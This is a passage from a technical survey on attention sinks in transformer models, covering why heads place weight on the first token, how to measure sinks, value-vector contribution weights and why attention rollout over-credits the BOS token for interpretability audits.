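5. The model's output there is a weighted sum of three value vectors. Those of the BOS token and of $z$ or $z'$ are almost zero, so the output always points along the trigger's value vector. Swapping $z$ for $z'$ can change its length but hardly its direction. With two or more content numbers, Ran-Milo can pick a difference that doesn't lie along that direction, so the model must get at least one of the two texts wrong by a fixed amount.

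This covers positions before the trigger. For later positions, Ran-Milo shows that the trigger can get hardly any weight, then moves it to the end of the text so that those positions come before it.

The result for deeper models is much weaker. In a stack of softmax attention layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. The proof again uses an ordinary token's weight on itself. If that weight is at least $\varepsilon$ in every one of $D$ layers, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the token's own contribution survives the stack. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four layers, that is only 0.0001, so the proof reaches a contradiction only if the model is far more accurate. Ran-Milo also trained a model with four layers of four heads. One head in the last layer put almost no weight on the BOS token, while others formed strong sinks.

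ReLU attention needs no sink because its weights can all be zero. In Ran-Milo's construction, token $i$ gives token $k$ the score

$$x_2^{(i)}\big(x_2^{(k)} + x_3^{(k)}\big),$$

where $x_2$ is the trigger flag and $x_3$ the ordinary-token flag. At a non-trigger position the first factor is zero, so every weight is zero and so is the output. At the trigger, the score is 1 for every token except the BOS token, and dividing by $j-1$ gives the exact average.

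The theorems are limited evidence about real transformers, because they concern one task and attention layers without feed-forward networks or residual connections. They don't give a value for $\eta$ that an auditor could compare with a real model's error. The BOS token is also the only token in the task without random content, whereas in real texts other tokens, such as full stops, could also serve as sinks. Most importantly, the theorems show that a head needs a sink when it must write nothing, so finding a sink doesn't prove that a head is writing nothing.

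Sinks can also form without softmax. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the computations of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model with no softmax attention, as an equivalent matrix of attention weights. The concentration on the first token rises with depth and dominates in the final layers. Ran-Milo's theorems do not cover such a model.

### Heads that switch between rest and work

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to that apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example sentence, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophes have the longest, so the head writes much more when it attends to an apostrophe than when it attends to the BOS token.

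Whether a head is active can also depend on the type of text. In an early example, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub. An auditor who tested it only on prose would conclude that it does nothing.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows how to express the switch as a number. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output at token $t$ is approximately

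$$o_t \approx g_t \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad g_t = 1 - A_{t,\text{sink}},$$

where $\tilde{A}_{tj}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The factor $g_t$ works like a volume control. It equals $\sigma(\ell_t - s_{t,\text{sink}})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $s_{t,\text{sink}}$ is the sink's score, and $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{s_{tj}}$ over all the other tokens.

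In the ten-key example, the sink scores 6 and the rest score 0, which gives $g_t = 0.02$. If one of the other tokens scores 9 instead, $g_t$ rises to 0.95. The sink's score therefore acts as a threshold that the scores of relevant tokens have to exceed. Without the sink, $g_t$ would always be 1. An auditor should check $g_t$ before interpreting the pattern among the remaining tokens, because even a striking pattern contributes very little when $g_t$ is 0.02.

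### Other explanations for sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too alike to be useful. They bound how strongly the final vector of token $j$ responds to a small change in token $i$:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)} \bar\alpha^{(2)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(L)}.$$

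The sum has one term for every route from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. Each term is the product of the attention weights along that route (with an allowance for the residual stream), and $C$ is a constant. Any attention weight on the sink is unavailable to the other routes, so a change spreads less.

They tested this by changing a single word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and running Gemma 7B with and without the BOS token. The change spread much further without the token. However, the comparison is weak because removing the token from Gemma may disrupt much more than mixing. In their own training runs, removing it from a small model trained with the BOS token always first raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

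Better evidence comes from small models that they trained on texts of different lengths. If sinks limit mixing, longer texts should produce more of them. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the length rose towards 2,048, although all the models reached similar losses. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. That holds for the Llama 3.1 family, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared five families of models and found a clear trend with size only in Pythia.

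The mixing account is largely compatible with the idea that heads use sinks to write nothing, since a head that writes nothing also mixes nothing. The two accounts differ on why writing nothing is useful. Su and colleagues' survey lists further proposals, including one in which sink tokens serve as fixed reference points that organise the vectors of all other tokens.

To find out when sinks appear, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters many times, with one setting changed each time. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, but did not appear when there was too little training data. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, 15 percent of heads had a sink. The share was 41 percent at a weight decay of 0.5 but near zero at 5.0, where the model also predicted text badly. When every training text had the same token in second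 or third place, the sink moved to that token.

One of their experiments tested the role of the small value vector directly by giving every head an extra key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73 percent of heads and disappeared from the first token. When they fixed the extra value vector at a length of 20 instead, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5 percent of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26 percent. The models' losses barely changed. Heads therefore seem to need a key that can take attention weight without adding much to their output, which a key with a long value vector can't do.

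*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to particular parameters in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The model's heads add a constant vector, the query bias, to every query, so each key's score includes a term that is the same whichever token is attending. This term is unusually large for the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and the first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with three very large entries. The key matrix aligns these entries with the query bias. The researchers disrupted each part of this mechanism on 300 texts of 40 tokens and measured the average attention weight on the first position.

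| Change to the model | Weight on first position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the enormous entries | 0.367 |
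| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Erasing the token makes almost no difference, so the attention weight on it in GPT-2 can't be evidence that the word was relevant. But an auditor can't use this circuit as a general detector because, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, models that lack any one of query biases, feed-forward networks or position encodings also develop sinks. Their account explains how GPT-2 builds a sink, but not why. For an unfamiliar model, an auditor has to measure where the weight goes.

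### Measuring where the weight goes

The usual criterion comes from Gu and colleagues. For a text of $T$ tokens, they average the weight that position $k$ receives from itself and every later position:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}.$$

A head has a sink at $k$ if $\alpha_k > \epsilon$, and the share of such heads measures how common the sink is across the whole model. The paper uses $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and averages over 100 texts. It says there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and that 0.3 was picked because it is fairly strict and the result doesn't change too much with text length.

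Short texts still cause false positives. The first token can attend only to itself, the second can attend to two tokens, and so on. A head that spreads its weight evenly therefore gives the first token an average of $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$. This average is 0.07 for 64 tokens but 0.31 for nine, so the head would meet the criterion for a sink on a nine-token prompt. Ran-Milo and colleagues avoid most of this bias by averaging only over the second half of each text.

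The auditor should present texts in the format used in training. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token always first. In that model, 91 percent of heads had a sink when the token was present, and 0.05 percent did when it was absent. In a model trained without a BOS token, 65 percent of heads used whatever token came first as the sink.

Sinks are so common that an auditor learns little about a head by finding one in it. At a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found them in 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B version and 78 percent in the 405B version. At a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found them in 99 percent of heads in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different texts, but much of the gap between the 8B models probably comes from the threshold, so an auditor should report the share of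 heads with sinks at several thresholds.

A head may also attend to the first token because that token matters, especially in a model without a BOS token. Replacing the text with random tokens helps distinguish the two cases, because attention weight that stays on the first token can't depend on the text's meaning. Gu and colleagues ran this test and another in which the whole text is one repeated token.

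| Model | Heads with a first-token sink: normal text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

In Mistral and Llama, identical tokens at the start of a text get identical internal vectors, so every copy is an equally good sink and the attention weight spreads over all of them. The zeros in the last column therefore don't show that these heads found something to attend to. A text with long runs of one token, such as a table full of dashes, could hide sinks in the same way.

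### Sinks in other places

The same formula works for any position, so an auditor should compute it for all of them. Guo and colleagues note that a delimiter token can act as a sink in Llama 2, and Gu and colleagues mention other work in which full stops and line breaks do. These sinks have no fixed position and differ between models, so averaging by position across texts will blur them. Grouping the weights by token type makes them easier to see.

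Some models give each head a learned sink that isn't a token. An attention map that shows only tokens omits this sink, so its rows add up to less than one. The auditor has to count both learned sinks and tokens that act as sinks, because *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token stayed the main sink in some heads even after the developers added a learned one.

Many image models have a class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. In three such models, Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main sink in early layers and that image patches are the main sinks in deeper layers. In one of them, DINOv2-L, certain heads had a sink on nearly 80 percent of images while neighbouring heads never had one. An auditor who checked only the class token would miss the sinks in deeper layers, which look as if the head is responding to part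 of the picture.

In models that handle both pictures and text, sinks can carry over from the image encoder or form in the language layers, and *BOS Summary* (2026) describes work that separates the two. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) uses pictures in which the correct region is known, and counts an image token as a sink if it lies outside that region and gets more than 100 times its even share of attention. With 1,000 image tokens, that is a tenth of all the attention on the image. Heads that gave 80 percent of their image attention to sinks gave the correct region only a tenth of an even share, although they could have put the other 20 percent there. Heads that gave less than half to sinks gave the correct region 10 to 30 times an even share. To locate what the model used in a picture, an auditor would do better to select this second group than to average over all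 heads.

### Variation within a head, and what the criterion misses

Averaging over texts hides heads that put most of their weight on the sink for some types of text but not others. Suppose a head gives its sink 0.95 of the weight on prose and 0.20 on code. On an even mixture the average is 0.58, well above the usual threshold, so a filter that drops sink heads would drop this one even when the auditor is explaining an answer about code. The share of heads with a sink doesn't reveal the problem, because it can stay the same while different heads use the sink on each type of text. Gu and colleagues found that this share hardly changes across 17 types.

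The same happens within a text. If the apostrophe head attends mostly to the sink at 98 of 100 tokens and is active at the other two, its average sink weight is about 0.96. The auditor should therefore record the distribution of $g_t$ for each head, over tokens and over types of text, and use the value at the relevant token when explaining a single prediction. A head with a high average sink weight and a few large values of $g_t$ is active only on particular inputs, which the auditor can identify from the tokens where $g_t$ is large.

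Checking attention weights also misses heads that output almost nothing for other reasons. A head can spread its weight over many tokens and still output little because their value vectors are short or cancel out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared several ways of identifying inactive heads in Llama-3.1-8B, some based on attention weights and some on value vectors or outputs, and the methods identified different sets of heads.

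The opposite error is to treat every sink as empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms* describes a dispute among researchers over whether the sink is a null position or a place where the model stores information for later use. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with high BOS sink scores has little effect, especially in deeper layers, while *BOS Summary* cites an analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input. A weight of 0.98 is consistent with either view, because it doesn't show the length or direction of the vector it multiplies.

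## Measuring what an attended token contributes

To know how much a token contributed, an auditor needs the length and direction of its value vector as well as its attention weight.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts that Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the prediction, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't fully rule out attention as an explanation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry removed random parts of a prompt, recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, and learned one coefficient per head so that a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted those changes. These sums performed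 about as well as methods that repeat many ablations for every new answer, while plain averages over all heads were sometimes quite inaccurate. Attention weights can help predict which parts of a prompt matter, once ablations have shown which heads to rely on. But each coefficient applies to a whole head, so it can't show whether the head's weight on one token added anything.

### Weight times length

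Before a value vector reaches the residual stream, it passes through an output matrix $W_O$, which gives it the same number of entries as the stream. With $\tilde v_j = v_j W_O$, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j.$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of its term in this sum, $A_{ij}\|\tilde v_j\|$. They tried this on BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph. It had suggested that heads do this when they have nothing to add, but nobody had shown that attending to the separator adds nothing.

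Kobayashi and colleagues found that an attended separator token adds little in BERT. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors, but a word's frequency had almost no relation to the attention it received, so an attention map would not show this difference. In a German-to-English translation model, their measure, which combines attention weight with vector length, matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did. People had annotated the correct matches, so this check is independent of the model.

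Length alone still doesn't account for cancellation. Two tokens with long vectors in opposite directions both look important, even if the vectors sum to zero. This is common. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a token's value vector and its layer's output is centred near zero, so tokens oppose the output about as often as they reinforce it.

### Adding direction

That measurement comes from Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who add direction to the measure. A token's *contribution weight* is the signed share of the output that its weighted vector supplies, measured along the output's own direction:

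$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

An attended token's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A negative contribution means that the token's value vector has a component in the opposite direction to the output.

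Suppose a head attends to three tokens, the first of which is a sink. The weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the value vectors after the output matrix are $(-0.1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The output is

$$0.90\,(-0.1, 0) + 0.08\,(2, 0) + 0.02\,(0, 1) = (0.07,\ 0.02),$$

which has a squared length of 0.0053. For the sink, the three factors are 0.90, 1.37 and −0.96, and their product is −1.19.

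| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution within the head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (sink) | 0.90 | 0.09 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In an attention map, the first token, which is the sink, would appear to be the head's main source. Multiplying weight by vector length puts the second token ahead, but the sink still gets a third of the total. The contribution weights show that the sink mostly cancels the second token. Without the sink's vector, the output would be $(0.16, 0.02)$, more than twice as long as the actual output.

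### Shares of almost nothing

The three contributions add up to one. They always do, because the weighted vectors add up to the output:

$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \sum_j A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \frac{\langle o_i, o_i\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1.$$

Within a single head, this measure has the same flaw as the attention weights, because the contributions add up to the same total on every input. Dividing all three value vectors by a thousand would leave every contribution unchanged, even though the head's output would shrink to almost nothing. If the head put all its weight on the sink, the output would be $(-0.1, 0)$ and the sink's contribution would be exactly 1. In a completely dormant head, the contribution map is therefore identical to the attention map it was meant to correct.

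Near-cancellation is also a problem. If the sink's value vector were $(-0.17, 0)$ instead of $(-0.1, 0)$, the output would shrink to $(0.007, 0.02)$ and the contributions would become −2.39, 2.49 and 0.89. The third token's contribution would rise from 0.08 to 0.89, although neither its weight nor its value vector would change.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version across heads, which helps with both problems. It uses the same formula, but $o_i$ is now the combined output of all the heads in the layer, so a head that writes very little gets small numbers. The contributions add up to one over all tokens and heads together. Suppose the layer has one other head, which writes $(0.93, -0.02)$. The layer's output is then $(1, 0)$, and the three tokens contribute −0.09, 0.16 and 0 through the first head, for a total of 0.07. The other head contributes the remaining 0.93.

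The total is still fixed for the layer. If the layer's output has length 1 and the residual stream has length 100 at that token, the contributions divide up a change of about 1 percent. The third token's contribution is zero, but it does write something at right angles to the layer's output, which the other head happens to cancel. A later layer may also read a direction that makes up little of this layer's output, so a token with a small contribution may still have passed on something useful.

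An auditor should report two relative lengths alongside the contributions: the length of the head's output relative to the average head in its layer, and the length of the layer's output relative to the residual stream. Relative lengths are better here because raw lengths are hard to compare between layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

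Their results also show how much an auditor can miss without measuring output length. They could zero 12 percent of heads with little loss of accuracy when they chose the heads using the best measure for each model other than first-token attention, usually relative output length. When they used first-token attention, they could zero only 4.6 percent. The gap was largest in the OLMo-2 models, but in three of the 14 models first-token attention did as well or slightly better.

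The cutoff on relative output length also varied less across benchmarks than the cutoff on first-token attention. Flagging 15 percent of the heads in one OLMo-2 model required a first-token attention cutoff of 0.077 on one benchmark and 0.265 on another. The cutoff on relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three benchmarks tested.

### Testing the measures by removing tokens

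Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights pick out tokens that the model needs. They used four language models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In every head, they scored each token $j$ of a text of $T$ tokens by its average absolute contribution to its own position and all later ones,

$$\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} |\hat c_{ij}|,$$

where $\hat c_{ij}$ is the version across heads. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the rise in perplexity. In a second test they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead. A good ranking should do a lot of damage in the first test and little in the second.

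They compared this ranking with three others, based on attention weight, on weight times length, and on weight times length divided by the length of the layer's output. On mathematical word problems, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models. Results on educational web pages were similar, except that DeepSeek-7B behaved somewhat differently when the highest-scoring tokens were removed. Adding direction improved the ranking more than either length correction did. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight.

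The test somewhat favours the measure. Setting a token's value vector to zero reduces the layer's output along its original direction by exactly that token's contribution, so the measure predicts the first effect of the removal by construction. The evidence for the measure is that the ranking still predicts damage after the change has passed through all the later layers. Because the scores are averages over many positions, the test supports a ranking of tokens over a whole text but doesn't check the explanation of a single prediction.

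In the main experiment, Cunningham and Cirone also never removed sinks, which they identified as tokens whose vectors had a cosine above 0.95 with the BOS token. They judged that deleting sinks damages the model so badly that it would confuse a test of which meaningful tokens matter. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed. Removing the tokens with the most attention first made the models collapse at once, because the sinks were at the top of the ranking. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, so the damage grew more gradually. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, Qwen3-8B got worse early, because it has several sinks and most measures ranked them as unimportant.

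Cunningham and Cirone take the collapse as a sign that attention wrongly identifies sinks as critical. But their test counts a ranking as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so attention does better here, and the model does need the sinks. Attention weights are misleading because they make a structural selection look as if the token's content mattered. Contribution weights can mislead in the opposite way, by giving a low score to a token that the model can't do without. An auditor should use contribution weights to compare ordinary tokens and test the sinks separately by ablation.

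### Why attention says little about the first token

Cunningham and Cirone tested which of the three factors matters most by measuring how much of the variance in contributions from Llama-3.1-8B each factor, or product of two factors, could explain. The product of all three explains all of the variance because it is the contribution.

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
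| Relative value length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Direction | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, the attention weight explains about 8 percent of the variance, while value length and direction together explain 73 percent. For later tokens, the attention weight is the best single factor but explains less than half of the variance. The figures for mathematical word problems are nearly the same.

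The first token's contribution does depend on its attention weight, contrary to the paper's wording, because the weight multiplies everything else. But the weight is high in most heads, so it can't explain much of the variation in contribution between them, however large its effect. Two heads with the same weight on the first token can receive very different contributions from it, and the weights give almost no indication of how those contributions differ.

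On average, the first token received 0.708 of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but supplied only 0.142 of the layers' output. Cunningham and Cirone report that accounting for direction as well as value length lowers the first token's share further than accounting for length alone, but their figures don't fully support this. In the smallest Llama model, adding direction raises the share from 0.147 to 0.243, and the rows for the 3B and 8B models are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. The gap between attention and contribution is large in all three rows, so it is better supported than the comparison between the two corrections.

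### Whether sinks are idle

According to the no-operation account, a head attends to a sink to write almost nothing, and the sink is empty. Some of the disagreement with this account comes from differing definitions of a sink. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it carries little information, so their definition rules out informative sinks. Fesser and colleagues call any position that attracts disproportionate attention a sink, without specifying what it does.

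With the second definition, both kinds turn up in one model. Fesser and colleagues plotted every sink in the image model DINOv2-G by two numbers. One was the length of its value vector relative to those of other tokens. The other was the stable rank of the head's output matrix $O$,

$$\frac{\|O\|_F^2}{\|O\|_2^2},$$

which is close to 1 when every token receives the same vector, scaled up or down. In one group, mostly in early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. In the other, mostly in deeper layers, the value vectors had ordinary lengths and the stable rank was about 1, so the head was sending one substantial vector to all tokens. In the first group, replacing the sink's vector with an ordinary token's vector was disruptive, although setting it to zero was not. Those heads depend on the sink's vector being small.

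Cunningham and Cirone object that even a small value vector can affect the model's output. They shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity on 128 texts. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. It should hardly have changed if the token were only a place to put surplus attention weight.

In their explanation, the sink cancels part of what ordinary tokens contribute. The value vectors of those tokens tend to point in a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them, so the many small weights that a head can't avoid giving them add up to a larger output in that direction. The sink's value vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2, and removes part of that sum, as in the three-token example. When they set the sink's value vector to zero, the smallest head outputs all drifted towards the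 common direction.

It follows that a head is not quietest when the sink has all the weight. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the sink, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ the inner product of that average with the sink's vector $\tilde v_1$. Then

$$\|o\|^2 \approx \alpha^2\|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2,$$

which is smallest at

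$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2 - 2\gamma + \|\tilde v_1\|^2}.$$

Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.1, and the head spreads the rest of its weight evenly over many tokens whose vectors have length 1 and the cosines just given. Then $\kappa^2 = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.02$, so the output is shortest at $\alpha = 0.88$. Its length there is 0.08, compared with 0.10 when the sink has all the weight. At this minimum, 12 percent of the weight is on ordinary tokens, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the head is partly active.

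The no-operation account and Cunningham and Cirone's account differ mainly in how they explain a head's near-zero output. The first attributes it to a short vector, and the second to a short vector that also points in the right direction. Fesser and colleagues' bound is consistent with both, because it requires the vector to be exactly zero only if the sink has all the weight and the output is exactly zero.

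The two ablation results are harder to reconcile. Zeroing short sink vectors did little in the image models, while shrinking the first token's vector harmed Llama. Cunningham and Cirone didn't separate heads by the length of the sink's vector, so the damage may come from heads where that vector is long. Repeating their test separately on heads with short and long sink vectors would show whether it does.

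Even if the damage comes from the short vectors, it isn't evidence that the sink carries information about the text. The BOS token's value vector is the same for every text, so shrinking it removes a constant. Only the weight can vary with the text, so each head can add more or less of one fixed vector. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle sound and video as well as text, also describes the sink's vector as a shared bias added to every token's output. Turning the head outputs towards that vector improved the models' performance, so the bias is small but useful, and its role is structural in the terms used for ablations.

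### Sinks that mark other tokens

Sinks later in a text can attend to earlier tokens, so their value vectors can vary with the input. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such sinks "catch, tag, and release" other tokens. In their account, many tokens attend to the sink, the sink adds the same vector to all of them, and later layers use this shared vector to identify them.

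They use a small task to show that the mechanism can work. A two-layer model receives a list of numbers containing a separator and must output the average of the numbers after the separator. For the list 5, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.

1. In the first layer, every number after the separator scores the separator at about $s$ and puts nearly all its weight on it.
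2. The separator's value vector is $(0, s)$. Adding it turns each of these numbers into $(x, s-1)$, so a large second entry now marks them. The separator attends to itself and ends up near $(0, 0)$, without a mark.
3. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to the marked tokens and averages their first entries.

As $s$ grows, the output approaches the exact average. The separator looks like any other sink on an attention map, but its value vector is long, and the second layer couldn't find the right numbers without it.

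The evidence from full-size models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks in the third layer of Phi-3 Medium, and the tokens formed two clusters by which sink they attended to. A similar grouping was visible in layer 17. The theory predicts this grouping, but tokens that attend to different sinks also tend to be in different parts of the text, which could also separate them.

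They also compared ways of compressing the model to half its size. Some attention sinks disappeared under two methods and survived under a third. On an exam with up to five worked examples in the prompt, the third method's lead grew with the number of examples, and one of the others gained nothing from the examples. Compression changes much else in a model, so this only indirectly supports tags as the cause.

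A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, adds experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true. This shows that the tags contain the information, but a probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information.

Zhang and colleagues say that their account doesn't contradict the no-operation account. They suggest that the no-operation account describes the sink on the first token, while theirs describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports a finding that fits this division. Its detector of false statements uses only attention maps, yet it relies mostly on sinks whose value vectors happen to be long. But not every heavily attended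 token beyond the first contributes something. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in transformer-based image generators, the tokens that received the most attention were not needed to make the picture match its description, even in active heads.

### Giving the BOS token something to carry

*BOS Summary* tested what happens when the BOS token does carry information. While the model reads the prompt, the method lets the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at one layer and changes nothing else about the model. The experiments covered four vision-language models and two language models.

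In the unmodified models the researchers examined, the BOS token's internal vector was nearly the same for every input. After the change, they could use the vector to identify which of 500 inputs had produced it up to 68 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 percent by guessing. Average benchmark accuracy was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with the best competing method in the four vision-language models, 1.4 points higher in the language model Gemma-3-12B, and 3.6 points higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest gains are within the roughly one-point variation between runs. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, and work on the closest earlier method had found only marginal gains from this step alone.

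Later layers then attended less to the BOS token, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most accuracy, so the size of the drop doesn't explain the gains.

The experiment shows that later tokens can use what the BOS position holds, but the nearly constant vectors indicate that unmodified models don't send information about the input through that position. For an ordinary model with a BOS token, the auditor can therefore rule out the token's content as a reason for a particular answer, even when ablation shows that the model depends on the token. For a sink later in the text, the auditor must also replace its value vector with the one from the equivalent sink in another text. If the output changes, the sink was passing on something specific to the input.

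## Tracing attributions through the whole network

Many explanations trace a model's final output back through every layer to the words of the prompt. They often attribute much of the output to the BOS token, even though its internal vector is nearly the same for every text.

One reason credit can accumulate on the first token is that, in most language models, this token can attend only to itself. When a method traces an output backwards, any credit that reaches the first token stays there through the layers below, and each of those layers can add more from other tokens.

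### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses only the attention weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, describe the procedure. It averages the attention weights of all heads in layer $\ell$ into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, then mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each token keeps through the residual stream:

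$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I.$$

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives each input token a share of the final token.

Suppose every head gives the BOS token a weight of 0.9. In each layer, half of each token's credit stays on that token and half moves according to the attention weights, so $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ of the credit on other tokens stays off BOS. After 12 layers, $0.55^{12} \approx 0.0008$ of it is still off BOS, so BOS has about 99.9 percent of the rolled-out weight. With a weight of $a$ in each of $L$ layers, the BOS share is $1 - (1 - a/2)^L$.

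| Weight on BOS in every layer | Share after 1 layer | After 12 layers | After 32 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 45% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 96.8% | 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 85.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 46.0% | 80.6% |

High weights on the first token are realistic, since Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and similar models, this token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads. But rollout can favor the first token even without an attention sink. If every token of a ten-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token still ends up with about 85 percent of the last token's rollout after 12 layers. An auditor should therefore compare the model's rollout with the rollout for even attention.

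*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollouts for six models, three of which read in both directions. In all six, the weight fell mostly on a few unimportant tokens, and the rollouts of different sentences were hard to tell apart. *ASAP* (2026) relies on this concentration when it uses rollout to discard redundant image tokens. It treats the sink as a point where weight accumulates and measures how far other tokens are from it. This use of rollout is reasonable, but a map that looks nearly the same for every sentence can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

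### Gradients and frozen attention weights

Gradient methods also take into account what the attended tokens pass on. The usual target is a *logit*, the score that the model gives a candidate next token before a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest version multiplies each token's input vector $x_t$ by the gradient of the logit $z$:

$$R_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t}.$$

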